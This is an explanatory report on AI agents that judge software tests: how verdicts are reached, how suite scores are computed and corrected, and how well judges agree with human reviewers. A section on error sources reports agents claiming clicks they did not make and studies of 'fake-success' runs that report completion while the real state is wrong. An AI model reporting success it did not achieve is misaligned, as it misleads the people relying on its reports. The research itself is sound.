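# Reliability of test verdicts given by AI agents, and how the wording of tests changes the scores

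## How an AI agent runs a test and reaches a verdict

Testing a program means running it and comparing what it does with what it should do. In automated testing, a programmer usually writes that comparison as code. Language models that can operate a web browser have also made agent-judged tests practical. In these, a person writes the test in ordinary language, and an AI agent (a language model connected to tools for clicking, typing and reading the screen) carries it out on the running software and then marks it as passed or failed. The agent's decision is the verdict. Some systems also allow a verdict of "inconclusive" for runs that went wrong for reasons that may be unrelated to the software.

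A test is a sequence of steps ("click on Register"), and a suite is a set of tests. The verdicts on a suite are usually combined into one number, the suite score, which is most often the share of tests passed. Companies use that score to accept or reject software, and benchmarks use it to rank AI models by the applications they write, so a wrong verdict can affect these decisions and rankings. A false fail is a fail verdict on software that works, and a false pass is a pass verdict on software that does not. The judge is the model that gives the verdict, whether it operates the software itself or only reads a record of a session. The judge prompt is the instruction on how to decide, and it stays the same from test to test while the steps change.

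### One test, written as prose and as code

Salva and Taguelmimt (2025), in *On the Soundness and Consistency of LLM Agents for Executing Test Cases*, give a small example in both forms. A visitor to the website of their university, Clermont Auvergne in France, wants to find news about a project called ARTEMIS. The plain-language version of the test has five lines. In the first three, the agent has to open the university's English site, follow the "European University" link and then follow the "ALL NEWS" link. The last two are assertions, statements that must be true of the page for the test to pass. The first is that the page contains links, and the second is that the term ARTEMIS appears among them.

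The coded version is a script for Selenium, a library that drives a browser from a program. The script finds the first link by its position, as the fifth item of the first list in the header's navigation bar. If a designer adds a menu item before it, the script clicks on the wrong thing, even though the site still works. That fragility is the main reason people want tests in prose. The script's advantage is that its assertion has exactly one meaning and always returns the same answer on the same page. It collects every link on the page and returns true if the text of any of them contains the string "ARTEMIS". This check covers both of the written assertions, since a page with an ARTEMIS link has links.

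Coded assertions can test even a running multiplayer game. In *GameEngineBench*, La, Jo and colleagues (2026) gave AI models 110 tasks, each of which was to add a missing feature to an existing Unreal Engine 5 game. Once a model has finished, the grader copies in hidden tests, compiles them with the model's code and runs them, many inside a live game session. In 71 of the tasks, further copies of the game connect to that session as other players. A submission passes if it builds and every test passes. Crashes, missing results and timeouts count as failures. AI models helped write the tests, but no model or person takes part in the verdict. When La and colleagues graded all 1,210 submissions a second time, every verdict was the same.

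This takes a lot of work (1,114 tests for 110 tasks, with two game developers reviewing each task), and the verdicts can still be wrong. La and colleagues planted 567 faults in correct solutions, and the tests caught 550. The other 17 are false passes, but they are the same on every run, so someone can find them and write better tests.

Coded assertions also require software with a known structure. GameEngineBench can use them because each task starts from an existing project. A model that writes a web application from scratch chooses its own layout, button labels and internal names, so a script written in advance could not find the elements it needs to check. *GLM-5* (2026), the GLM-5 Team's report on the language model of that name from the Chinese company Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University, adds that faults in the visible part of a web application often appear only when a user clicks a button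 or resizes a window. Its benchmark therefore gives each application that builds successfully to an agent, Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4.5. For every item on a checklist, the agent reads the source code, operates the live application, inspects the terminal output and gives a pass or a fail.

Other benchmarks work similarly. Vibe Code Bench has agents test whole applications written by AI models. La and colleagues describe PlayCoder as one of the alternatives to their own approach. In PlayCoder, an agent plays the generated game through its interface and then decides whether the game behaves correctly.

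Software teams use the same kind of test on their own products. The messaging company Slack has run a trial, and the monitoring company Grafana Labs announced an experimental service in July 2026 (*Get an agent to test for you with Agentic Testing*). The customer describes a user's path, such as logging in, adding an item and checking out. An agent follows it in a real browser and returns a pass or fail for each step, with logs and a recording. Grafana Labs advertises that the agent adapts when the interface changes, but this can also hide faults. If the checkout button is broken and the agent finds another route to the checkout page, the run may pass without the team learning that the button is broken.

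### From instruction to verdict

Many products give little detail about how they get from the instruction to the verdict, so this section follows a procedure that Salva and Taguelmimt published in full. In their procedure, a test is a series of navigation actions followed by a series of assertions about the last page reached. The ARTEMIS test has three actions and two assertions. There is a check before and after each action, and separate agents handle navigation, readiness and assertions.

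Before clicking "ALL NEWS", for example, the program checks whether the page is ready for the click. A coded rule looks for an element of that name in the page's content and requires it to be a link or a button. If the rule returns true, the run continues without using a language model. If it returns false, the program sends a language model a list of the page's elements, each with an identifier, a description and a type, and asks whether the click is possible. The program uses the model as a fallback because nobody can write rules for every way of building a web page.

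The navigation agent then acts using Stagehand, a framework that turns plain-language instructions into browser operations. The agent is prompted to identify the element in the instruction, find the exact match on the page and operate it with a function such as click or fill. It returns a list of facts and a flag marking the task as complete or incomplete.

Salva and Taguelmimt call the third part "observe." The program checks whether it can detect a change in the display and whether the agent reported success. It does this without a new request to a model. If either answer is no, the run stops.

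After the last action, the program checks the assertions. It splits each compound assertion into its elementary parts and, where it can, translates each part into a coded rule. For example, "Assert that 'x' is present" becomes a search for x in the content of the page. If the rule returns true, the assertion holds. If it returns false, or if no rule fits, the program passes the assertion to a model. The paper gives "Assert that the page has links" as an example of an assertion that needs the model. The model is prompted to pick out the elements relevant to the assertion, extract their descriptions and types, check whether any of them satisfy it, and answer true or false. The test passes if every assertion is true, and the run ends with a fail at the first false one.

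The program applies the rule first and accepts a "yes" as final, but it sends every "no" to a model, which may overturn it. An assertion can therefore pass on code alone, while every fail depends on a model's judgment. Suppose a test asserts that the word "Error" is not present, and broken software shows it. The rule finds the word and correctly returns false. The program then calls a model, which may return true. The fallback keeps overly narrow rules from failing working software, but it also lets a model pass a defect that code has already found.

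### When a run is inconclusive

The inconclusive verdict is meant to keep the agent's own errors from being counted as failures of the software. Salva and Taguelmimt call it a "protective verdict" in the version of the paper that appeared at the ENASE conference in 2026. The events that lead to this verdict differ between versions of the paper, and Salva changed them again when extending the procedure in *Reliable Execution of Natural Language Test Cases for GUI Applications*.

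| Event | Salva and Taguelmimt, 2025 | Salva and Taguelmimt, 2026 | Salva, extended version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step is ambiguous and the agent cannot rewrite it | no rule | no rule | inconclusive |
| Page is not ready for the action | inconclusive | inconclusive | fail |
| Nothing happens after the action | inconclusive | inconclusive | inconclusive |
| Agent returns an error | inconclusive | inconclusive | inconclusive |
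| Software responds with something unexpected | no separate rule | fail | fail |
| An assertion is false | fail | fail | fail |
| All assertions are true | pass | pass | pass |

The second row matters most. If the university deletes the "ALL NEWS" link by mistake, a test should catch the defect. Under the two earlier versions, the page counts as not ready for the click, so the run ends as inconclusive. In the extended version, the same run ends in a fail. Salva also took the model out of the readiness check at this point, so the coded rule decides alone. I think most testers would find this trade sensible, but working pages can now fail, because the rule for clicks, as published, accepts only links and buttons and not other clickable elements.

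A trial of the extended version shows how much the third verdict, inconclusive, can matter. Salva ran 65 tests twenty times each on working applications, with the open model Llama 3.3 70B in all the agents' roles. Six tests had at least one run that did not pass, and every such run ended as inconclusive rather than as a false fail. The GLM-5 judge can choose only pass or fail, so it has to record a stalled browser or a misread page as one or the other.

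### Where wrong verdicts come from

A false fail can start at any stage. The readiness rule may be too narrow. The navigation agent may open the wrong page, so that the assertion is judged false even though the page is read correctly. The model that evaluates the assertion may also get it wrong on the right page. Salva and Taguelmimt found that some pages were too long for some models to process in full, and their own code for extracting page content lost the structure of tables. Ambiguous assertions also contribute, because two models can interpret the same sentence differently.

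The navigation agent causes the most trouble because it can report a click that it did not make, or that it made on the wrong element. Salva and Taguelmimt noticed this when assertions failed for no apparent reason, so they built a separate suite of 29 tests without navigation to measure the reading of assertions by itself. The observe check stops the run if the agent clicks and the page doesn't change, but it misses a click on the wrong link, such as the one next to "ALL NEWS", because the page changes and the agent reports success, which satisfies both conditions.

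Research on agents that operate software for other purposes suggests that this is a common way to fail. *Beyond Sequential Interaction* (2026), a study of several agents working in parallel on computer tasks, reviewed 125 failed tasks by hand and found that in 111 of them the system had reported success while the true state of the computer was wrong. *Understanding Tool-Mediated Interaction Failures in Agentic GUI Software* (2026) traces 88 of 335 failures to evidence about the screen that did not match the live screen. One desktop agent always gave its model a display size of 1920 by 1080 pixels, even when the real size was different, so the model aimed its clicks for the wrong screen size. The same study describes "fake-success" cases, in which the software accepts that a task is complete without any evidence from the screen. *Don't Act Blindly* (2026) reports that many designs lack even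 a simple check for a visible change, and that agents without it tend to repeat an action that has no effect.

Bardet, Zermache and colleagues (2026), in *Specializing LLM Agents for Natural Language GUI Test Execution*, measured how much such silent errors distort what follows. A second, stronger agent carried out each action from the same starting page. If the two resulting pages differed, the program continued from the stronger agent's page. Without this correction, the agents' measured abilities were off by up to 44%, with the largest error in a three-billion-parameter model, the smallest size they tried. The correction is only as good as the stronger agent, which is itself a language model.

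An agent on the wrong page usually reports a false fail, but it reports a false pass if the assertions are also true of that page. In the ARTEMIS test, "The page has links" is true of almost any page on a university website, so only the second assertion can reveal that the agent is on the wrong page. An ARTEMIS headline on the home page would satisfy that assertion before the agent clicked anything. To keep false passes rare, Salva requires that each action be possible on only one page and that the assertions together be true of only one page.

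One of his own examples seems to break the second condition. It registers a new customer in an online shop, and its last two lines click "Continue" and then assert that "Continue" is displayed. The button is already on the form before the click, so if the shop rejects the registration and shows the form again, "Continue" is still there and the coded rule returns true without calling a model. Unless the program recognises the returned form as an unexpected response, the test passes even though the registration failed. A better judge would not fix this, because the fault is in the test.

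Salva also requires each agent to be right at least 93.32% of the time, a threshold borrowed from industrial quality control. If each of the five steps of the ARTEMIS test went right with that probability, independently of the others, all five would go right in only about 71% of runs.

### Reliability, validity and agreement

A measurement is reliable if it repeats and valid if it measures what people say it measures. GameEngineBench shows how a test suite could be reliable but less valid. The benchmark's verdicts repeat exactly. La and colleagues calculated that removing the tests that run a full game session would raise every model's score by 12.7 to 20.9 percentage points. The reduced suite's verdicts would presumably repeat just as exactly, but it would give models credit for features that break in a running game.

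Even the reliability of agent-judged tests is in question. Verdicts can change when the same agent repeats a test with identical wording, which is called rerun noise. They can also change when someone rephrases an instruction without changing its meaning. The rewording effect is the amount of change beyond rerun noise.

To find out whether verdicts are right, researchers usually compare them with those of human testers, and the obvious figure is the percentage of tests on which the two agree. That percentage can mislead when most tests pass, because two raters who pass nearly everything will agree most of the time whatever they look at. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

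kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means as much agreement as chance would produce, and a negative value means less agreement than chance would produce. Suppose two raters each pass 90 tests out of 100 and agree on 84. If they gave their verdicts independently, they would both pass a test with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and both fail it with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so chance would give 82% agreement. Kappa is then (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.11.

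The counts in the example explain the low kappa. The raters agree on 82 passes and 2 fails. Each rater marked ten tests as fails, but only two of these were the same tests, and one match would be expected by chance. If the aim was to find broken software, they hardly agree at all. Had each rater passed half of the tests, the same 84% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.68. Kappa measures agreement, not correctness, so two judges that make the same mistakes can score close to 1.

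## How verdicts are combined into a suite score

An agent that tests a web application gives a verdict on every step, so one application can produce a hundred verdicts. The suite's designer has to decide how many steps a test can fail and still pass, and how to treat a run that produces no verdict. These decisions can change the score by tens of percentage points even when the software and the step verdicts stay the same.

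### The scoring rule of Vibe Code Bench

*Vibe Code Bench* (Tran, Nashold and colleagues, 2026) describes the March 2026 version of a benchmark from the evaluation company Vals AI that measures how well AI models build web applications from scratch. A model gets a short description of an application and up to five hours to build it. The 100 descriptions, 50 for validation and 50 for the published scores, come with 964 tests ("workflows" in the paper) containing 10,131 steps ("substeps"). A browser agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5 carries out the tests and marks each step as passed or failed.

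One of the applications is Zeeter, a small social network. In a ten-step test of its feed, the agent signs up, publishes two posts and signs out. It signs up again as a second user, likes the first post and switches back to the first account. Then it sorts the feed by "Newest" and checks that the second post is above the first. Finally, it sorts the feed by "Trending" and checks that the liked post has moved up.

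A test passes if at least 90% of its steps pass. An application's score is the share of its tests that pass, and the benchmark score is the mean over the 50 applications. Every application therefore has the same weight, however many tests it has. Applications have between 6 and 23 tests, so a single test contributes between 0.09 and 0.33 points to the benchmark score.

Tran and colleagues publish each score with a standard error, which is the standard deviation of the 50 application scores divided by the square root of 50. GPT-5.3-Codex came first in March with 61.77% and a standard error of 4.71 points, so its application scores had a standard deviation of about 33 points. They vary this much because many applications work either almost completely or hardly at all. If sign-up is broken in Zeeter, for example, nearly every test fails. Treating the 473 tests as independent would ignore this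 and give a standard error of only 2.2 points. Neither standard error accounts for a judge that is too strict or too lenient on every application, because that shifts the mean without adding much spread.

Tran and colleagues chose the 90% threshold to tolerate minor errors while still requiring a test to work almost completely. Krishnan (2025), in *Behind the Scenes of Vibe Code Bench*, writes that Vals AI based the figure on how often its human testers agreed with each other. The first reason concerns small defects in the application and the second concerns noise in the verdicts, but a failed step counts the same either way. Suppose that Zeeter's "Trending" option shows the newest posts first. Only the last of the feed test's ten steps would fail, so the test would pass even though half of what it was written to check is missing.

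In a test with fewer than ten steps, every step must pass to meet the 90% threshold, since eight out of nine is only 89%. Seven of the ten sample tests for Zeeter are that short, so for them "at least 90%" already meant "every step".

Vals AI's *Vibe Code Bench v1.1.1* (2026), released on November 23, drops the threshold, so a test now passes only if every step passes. A second judge checks each failed step against screenshots and other recorded evidence, and the fail counts only if the evidence supports it. Vals AI also moved to a newer browser agent and fixed or removed steps that were impossible or ambiguous. It then regraded the existing applications, and all the scores fell. Vals AI attributes the drop to the stricter rule. This is plausible, since the second judge can only turn fails into passes, but the effect of the rule alone is unknown because several things changed at once. On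 December 3, 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 led with 83.52%, followed by Claude Sonnet 5.5 with 80.88%. These scores are not comparable with those from March.

### Other ways to count

The choice of rule matters most for software that nearly works. If a version of Zeeter failed only the last step of each of the ten sample tests, it would pass 70 of the 80 steps.

| Scoring rule | Score |
|---|---|
| Every step must pass | 0% |
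| At least 90% of steps must pass | 30% |
| Half a point for each test that partly works | 50% |
| Share of all steps passed | 87.5% |

The share of all steps passed uses the most information, and no single verdict decides a whole test. Tran and colleagues rejected it because easy steps can hide a serious failure. Steps such as signing up and opening a page earn credit even if the feature being tested does not exist.

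Published results show similar gaps. The five best models in the March version of Vibe Code Bench had an average score of about 56%, but only 8.8% of their applications passed every test. A customer who needs a finished product might care more about the second number. Android Developers' *Leaderboard Archive* gives GPT-6 Astra a pass rate of 28.0% and an average completion rate of 82.2%. The two measures can also rank models differently. Gemini 3.8 Flash is slightly ahead of Claude Sonnet 5 on pass rate (8.0% to 6.7%) but well behind on completion (47.4% to 59.8%). Their pass rates are too close to separate them, so the average is more useful here.

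Partial credit is a compromise between these rules. In *EvoWeb*, Nukrai, Alon and colleagues (2026) have AI models extend a web application through ten successive requests, with a browser agent testing the result after each one. For each test, the judge answers yes (1 point), partial (0.5) or no (0). They call the half point a convention and note that another value would shift the scores. In a sample of 300 test runs that they checked by hand, the judge had answered yes 221 times, partial 22 times and no 57 times, which gives a score of 77.3%. The score would be 73.7% if partial were worth nothing and 81.0% if it were worth a full point.

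How Nukrai and colleagues combine the requests makes a larger difference. Their main score, Grade, is based on an imagined user who gives up once a request's result falls below some tolerance, and it averages over all tolerances from 0 to 1. Suppose a model scores 0.5 on one request and 1 on the other nine. The plain average is 0.95 whichever request went badly. Grade is also 0.95 if it was the last request, but only 0.50 if it was the first. This may describe users fairly, but it also means that an early wrong verdict can lower the score far more than the same mistake later. With a user who accepts only perfect results, the model Qwen3.8 moves from ninth place to second.

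Designers can also decide in advance which failures matter. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* describes a benchmark for code changes in which a solution passes if it meets every "blocker" criterion, meaning one whose failure a project's maintainer would treat as a hard stop. The benchmark reports a separate score alongside the pass rate. In the Zeeter test, the "Trending" check could be a blocker, while a missing confirmation message would not fail the test. This would handle minor defects better than a percentage does, but someone has to label the steps, and a false fail on a blocker would still fail the whole test.

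### Runs without a verdict

Some systems allow an inconclusive verdict, so their scores also depend on whether inconclusive runs count in the denominator. A suite of 100 tests with 70 passes, 20 fails and 10 inconclusive runs scores 70% if the inconclusive runs are counted and 77.8% if they are left out. If those ten runs had all reached a correct verdict, the score could have been anything from 70% to 80%.

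Leaving out the inconclusive runs assumes that they would have passed as often as the rest. This is probably too generous, because agents are more likely to get stuck on long tests and confusing pages, where defects may also be more common. It could even raise the score of software that stalls the agent. A rival program with 72 passes, 28 fails and no inconclusive runs would score 72% either way, which is below the first program's 77.8% when inconclusive runs are left out but above its 70% when they are counted.

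Counting inconclusive runs as fails has the opposite problem, since it would have turned every such run in Salva's trial on working applications into a false fail. Yet an inconclusive run can also hide a real defect, such as the deleted "ALL NEWS" link. The safest course is to publish the number of inconclusive runs next to the score, so that readers can calculate it either way.

Vibe Code Bench has no inconclusive verdict. In the March version, the agent may take at most 100 actions per test, and a run that returns no structured result, for example because it timed out, counts as a failed test. Under this rule, an application can't gain by making the agent hang, but it can lose a test because the agent was slow. If an application does not start, all its tests fail, which is easier to defend because a user could not have used the application either.

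Results in *WebUIProof* (Tsai, Mao and colleagues, 2026) show how much such a rule can matter. In this benchmark, models generate web interfaces. Partial completion earns half a point, and output that fails to build earns none. Among eight commercial models, Claude Sonnet 4 came first on general interfaces with 46.1%, and Llama 4 Maverick came sixth with 40.8%. Maverick's output failed to build 47% of the time, compared with 30% for Claude. If the score covered only output that builds, Maverick would come first with about 77%, and Claude would have about 66%. But that score would be a poor guide to which model to use, because it would ignore nearly half of Maverick's attempts.

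### How errors on single steps add up

Even a small error rate per step can fail a large share of working tests. Suppose the judge wrongly fails a working step 5% of the time, independently of the other steps. Under the 90% rule, a ten-step test passes if at most one step fails:

0.95^10 + 10 × 0.05 × 0.95^9 = 0.599 + 0.315 = 0.914

A nine-step test passes only if every step passes, which has probability 0.95^9, or 0.630. It has fewer chances to go wrong than a ten-step test, but it fails more than four times as often (37% of the time against 9%). The same happens at the next threshold, where a 19-step test passes 75% of the time and a 20-step test, which allows two failed steps, passes 92%.

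Merging two steps can therefore change a score. In the Zeeter feed test, "sign out" and "sign up as the second user" are separate steps, but the later switch back to the first account is a single step. If both switches were single steps, the test would have nine steps and no tolerance. On these assumptions, its chance of passing on working software would drop by 28 percentage points, even though the agent would do the same things.

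Setting the threshold at the rate of agreement between testers does not remove the noise either. If the judge wrongly failed 10% of working steps, a working ten-step test would lose one step on average, which the rule allows, but about 26% of these tests would lose two or more and fail. About 61% of working nine-step tests would fail.

These calculations assume that errors are independent, which they often aren't in practice. All ten sample tests for Zeeter start by creating an account, and an agent that can't operate the sign-up form will probably fail the later steps too. In the extreme case, the judge wrongly fails every step in 5% of the tests and no steps in the others. The error rate per step is still 5%, but 95% of working tests pass, whatever their length and whichever rule applies. The 63% figure is therefore not a prediction for any actual judge, and finding the real value requires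 counting wrong verdicts on whole tests.

### From the observed score to the true one

Working at the level of whole tests also makes it possible to estimate how far a suite score is from the truth. Let p be the share of tests that truly work, s the probability that the judge passes a working test, and f the probability that it passes a broken one. The working tests contribute p × s to the pass rate, and the broken ones add (1 − p) × f:

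observed pass rate = p × s + (1 − p) × f

Solving for p gives the correction:

p = (observed pass rate − f) / (s − f)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) credits the correction to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978 as a way to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. The correction requires s to be larger than f. If they are equal, broken tests pass as often as working ones, so the verdicts contain no information.

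If one system truly passes 80% of the tests and another 70%, a judge with s = 0.95 and f = 0.05 gives them observed scores of 77% and 68% on average, a gap of 9 points instead of 10. A second judge, with s = 0.80 and f = 0.10, gives them 66% and 59%, a gap of 7 points. The observed gap is the true gap multiplied by (s − f), which is 0.90 for the first judge and 0.70 for the second. The order of the two systems stays the same on average, but a smaller gap is harder to distinguish from chance. The second judge's scores also vary slightly more because they are closer to 50%. If the tests are independent, the second judge would need about twice as many as the first to detect the gap equally well.

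Apart from chance variation, the observed rate lies between f and s, so a judge with s = 0.80 could not score even perfect software much above 80%. Claude Fable 5.2's score of 83.52% therefore suggests that the current judge of Vibe Code Bench passes at least five in six of the working tests on that model's applications.

The formula also helps compare the scoring rules. The comparison again assumes ten-step tests and a judge that wrongly fails 5% of working steps. Each broken test is assumed to have exactly one broken step, which the judge wrongly passes 5% of the time. In the last row of the table, a second judge overturns four out of five false fails and no correct ones.

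| Rule | s | f | s − f |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 90% of steps must pass | 0.914 | 0.645 | about 0.27 |
| Every step must pass | 0.599 | 0.032 | about 0.57 |
| Every step must pass, with a review of fails | 0.904 | 0.046 | about 0.86 |

The 90% rule is lenient on working software, but it also passes almost two thirds of the broken tests because it allows the one real defect. Someone who considers that defect minor would call these passes correct. The strict rule fails many working tests but still separates good software from bad about twice as well. The review then restores s to its earlier level. This result supports the direction of the November change to Vibe Code Bench, but it depends on how careful the second judge is. If that judge also overturned one in five correct fails, f would rise to 0.22 and s − f would drop to about 0.69.

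### Estimating the two error rates

The correction requires values for s and f. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends estimating both from cases that people have labelled, and publishing a confidence interval with the corrected score. Tran and colleagues report the percentage of verdicts on which a judge and human testers agree, but s and f can't be worked out from that percentage alone because it combines the two kinds of error.

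The hand-checked sample from EvoWeb does allow an estimate of s and f. The judge fully passed 204 of the 212 tests that people had marked as working, so s is 0.96. It also passed 7 of the 62 that people had marked as failing, so f is 0.11. It passed 10 of another 26 that people had marked as partial. Counting these 26 as failing raises f to 0.19 and lowers s − f from 0.85 to 0.77. The estimate of f is also rough, because with only 62 failing cases its 95% confidence interval is about 0.06 to 0.22. When most of the software works, a random sample contains few failing cases for measuring f.

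A more balanced design starts from known defects and pairs each with a repaired version. In *Can Browser Agents Detect Accessibility Issues?*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) did this for 121 accessibility problems in web applications. Missing a problem counts as a false pass, and reporting it in the repaired version counts as a false fail, so the false-pass and false-fail rates are based on the same number of cases.

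A high f can make good scores meaningless. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a judge of AI agents that handle transactions caught only about a fifth of the problems, which corresponds to an f of about 0.8. Even if such a judge never failed anything that worked, it would give a 90% pass rate to a suite in which half the tests should fail.

The correction can't fix a judge of this kind, because dividing by (s − f) enlarges errors in the observed rate by the same factor as the gap between systems. An error of one point becomes 1.1 points when s − f = 0.9 and 5 points when s − f = 0.2. Errors in s and f add to this, and *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when the difference is small.

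### When the judge treats two systems differently

The correction depends less on independence between tests than the step calculation did, because the formula for the average holds even if wrong verdicts come in clusters. But clustering makes the score vary more than it would if the tests were independent, so a confidence interval that assumes independence is too narrow.

A difference in s or f between systems is more serious because it can reverse their ranking. Suppose system A truly passes 70% of the tests and system B 75%, but B uses unusual menus that the agent often misreads. The judge passes 95% of A's working tests and only 85% of B's, and f is 0.05 for both. A's observed score is then 68% and B's is 65%, so the better system ranks second. Correcting both scores with A's error rates gives 70% and 66.7%, which keeps the wrong order but looks more trustworthy.

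There is also some reason to expect f to differ between systems. Nukrai and colleagues sorted the failed tests of four models by cause. Build and runtime errors made up only 2.2% of the failures of Claude Fable 5, the strongest of the four, compared with 14% to 17% for the others. A larger share of its failures came from wrong values and styling. A judge will probably notice a crashed page more reliably than a wrong total, so it may pass a larger share of the tests that the strongest model should fail, which would exaggerate that model's lead. Checking for this requires hand-labelling a sample of tests from each system, since error rates measured on one system's applications may not hold for another's.

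## How often the verdicts match those of human testers

People can check the same software as a judge to find out how often it is wrong. In five such checks of judges for web applications, all from 2026, most judges agreed with people on 82% to 94% of verdicts, but one agreed on only 36%. The percentages may not be directly comparable, because people ran the tests themselves in some checks and mostly looked at the judge's screenshots in others.

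### Reviewers who ran every step

For the March 2026 version of Vibe Code Bench, Tran and colleagues had three models (Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6) build applications from the same six descriptions. The resulting 18 applications had 1,401 steps to check. For each application, two of three human reviewers carried out every step in a browser and marked it as passed or failed. They followed a shared rubric and did not know what the code looked like, which model had built the application or what the other reviewer had decided. Four models also judged the same steps, each evaluating every application once.

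| Judge | Agreement with reviewer A | With reviewer B | With reviewer C | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87.5% | 86.0% | 86.2% | 86.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 86.0% | 86.7% | 86.0% | 86.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86.4% | 84.5% | 83.7% | 84.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 48.0% | 33.5% | 31.8% | 36.1% |

Pairs of reviewers agreed on 88.6% to 93.6% of steps. Each pair shared only some of the applications, so this spread may come from differences between the applications rather than between the reviewers.

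Three of the judges are only a few points below the reviewers, but the gap in accuracy is probably larger than that. When a judge and a reviewer disagree, the reviewer is sometimes the one who is wrong. Two raters with error rates a and b agree when both are right or both are wrong. If their errors are independent, this gives:

agreement = (1 − a)(1 − b) + ab

The three pairs of reviewers agreed on 91.2% of steps on average, which corresponds to an error rate of about 4.6% for each reviewer. A judge that agrees with such reviewers on 86.4% of steps would be wrong on about 10%, or about twice as often as a reviewer. Tests in this benchmark have about ten steps, so the judge would average about one wrong step per test, though fewer tests would be affected if the errors cluster. This estimate is rough because an ambiguous step can mislead a reviewer and a judge in the same way, so that they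 agree on a wrong verdict.

GPT-5.2 agreed with the reviewers less often than a judge that tossed a coin for every verdict, which would agree about half the time. It also matched the other judges on only 33.1% to 38.8% of steps. Tran and colleagues do not explain the low agreement, but they take it as evidence that the choice of judge matters, and they use Claude Sonnet 4.5 for the published scores. GPT-5.2 can clearly handle web applications in general, since it tied for third place as a builder in the same benchmark.

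One possible explanation is that many of GPT-5.2's runs broke off early and the remaining steps counted as failed. A judge that marked every step as failed would agree with the reviewers only on the steps they had failed too, which could well be about a third of the steps in applications like these. GPT-5.2 cost $0.093 per test, compared with $1.48 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Short runs would fit that difference, although the models' prices may account for part of it. GPT-5.2's pass rate as a judge would help settle the matter, but Tran and colleagues do not publish it. Whatever the cause, a team that picked the cheapest judge without checking it against people would have published meaningless scores.

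### Reviewers who checked the judge's record

In October 2026, Nukrai and colleagues audited EvoWeb's judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, using a hand-checked random sample of 300 test runs, 100 from each of three types. Functional tests check a newly requested feature, integration tests check whether it works with an earlier one, and backward tests repeat a test from an earlier request. The reviewers saw the request, the test, and the judge's screenshots and actions, but not its verdict. If the screenshots were not enough, they opened the application. Like the judge, they answered yes, partial or no.

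| Test type | Agreement | Kappa | Mean score from people | Mean score from the judge | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functional | 87% | 0.69 | 0.775 | 0.770 | −0.005 (−0.055 to +0.045) |
| Integration | 88% | 0.74 | 0.720 | 0.770 | +0.050 (+0.009 to +0.091) |
| Backward | 88% | 0.71 | 0.755 | 0.780 | +0.025 (−0.027 to +0.077) |
| All | 87.7% | 0.72 | 0.750 | 0.773 | +0.023 (−0.004 to +0.051) |

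The judge disagreed with the reviewers on 13 of the 100 functional tests, yet the two mean scores differ by only half a percentage point because its overly strict and overly lenient verdicts nearly cancelled out. It disagreed on only 12 of the integration tests, but most of those errors were lenient, so its mean score was 5 points too high. The integration tests have the highest agreement and kappa of the three test types but the least accurate mean score, because agreement reflects how many errors there are, not whether they lean in the same direction.

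The evidence for leniency on integration tests is fairly weak. The interval only just excludes zero, and with three types of test there is about a 14% chance that at least one interval would do so even if the judge had no bias. If the leniency is real, integration tests are harder than the judge's scores suggest, which strengthens one of the main findings of Nukrai and colleagues, that these tests are the hardest. In the audit, the judge gave functional and integration tests the same mean score, while people scored the integration tests 5.5 points lower.

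Opposite errors cancel out only in averages, so the cancelling doesn't help a team that uses the verdict on a single test to decide whether to release a feature.

Reviewers agreed with the judge on 95.0% of the 261 runs they could assess from screenshots, but on only 15 (38.5%) of the 39 for which they had to open the application. Those 39 runs make up 13% of the sample but account for 24 of its 37 disagreements and every navigation error the reviewers found. This makes sense because a judge that goes to the wrong page, or stops before reaching the result, leaves screenshots that do not settle the question, and it bases its own verdict on the same poor evidence.

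This suggests that people could catch about 65% of the wrong verdicts by checking 13% of the runs, but only if a team could automatically identify the runs with insufficient evidence. The reviewers in this audit found those runs by looking through all 300.

Nukrai and colleagues also regraded the work of eight models with three other judges. The average Grade (the benchmark's main score) was 0.579 with Claude Sonnet 4.6, 0.556 with GPT 5.6 Terra, 0.533 with GLM 5.3 Flash and 0.457 with Qwen3.5 397B. Each of the other judges reversed the order of only two or three of the 28 pairs of models. The choice of judge therefore affects the scores a lot but the ranking little. Only Claude Sonnet 4.6 was compared with people, so the lower scores from Qwen3.5 could mean that it catches more defects or fails more working software. The result for GPT 5.6 Terra suggests that whatever went wrong with GPT-5.2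 in Vibe Code Bench does not affect every OpenAI model.

### Action limits and visual quality

Some wrong verdicts come from the limits that a benchmark sets for its judge. The judge in WebUIProof (October 2026) is Qwen2.5-VL 72B, an open model that can read images. Tsai and colleagues limited it to 5, 10 or 15 actions and compared its verdicts with human ones.

| Outcome | 5 actions allowed | 10 actions allowed | 15 actions allowed |
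|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with people | 80.0% | 84.0% | 86.7% |
| Ran out of actions | 6.7% | 3.3% | 0.0% |
| Action had no proper effect | 10.0% | 6.7% | 4.3% |
| Could not find the element | 3.3% | 6.7% | 9.0% |

With the benchmark's limit of 15 actions, no disagreement came from running out of actions. But the judge failed to find an element more often than before, probably because some runs now got far enough to meet this problem. A higher limit is unlikely to help much, because extra actions do not help the judge recognise a button. The percentages need some caution because it is unclear how many cases each column covers. Tsai and colleagues give the sample size as 100, but 86.7% of 100 is not a whole number.

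Tsai and colleagues also checked whether agreement depends on which model wrote the interface. Agreement was 86% for Claude Sonnet 4, 82% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 85% for a small Qwen model they trained themselves. With 100 samples from each, these differences could easily be chance. Complete reversals, where one side answered yes and the other no, occurred once for Claude, three times for Gemini and five times for the Qwen model. They do not report which side was more lenient, so it is unclear from these counts whether the judge favours any of the three models.

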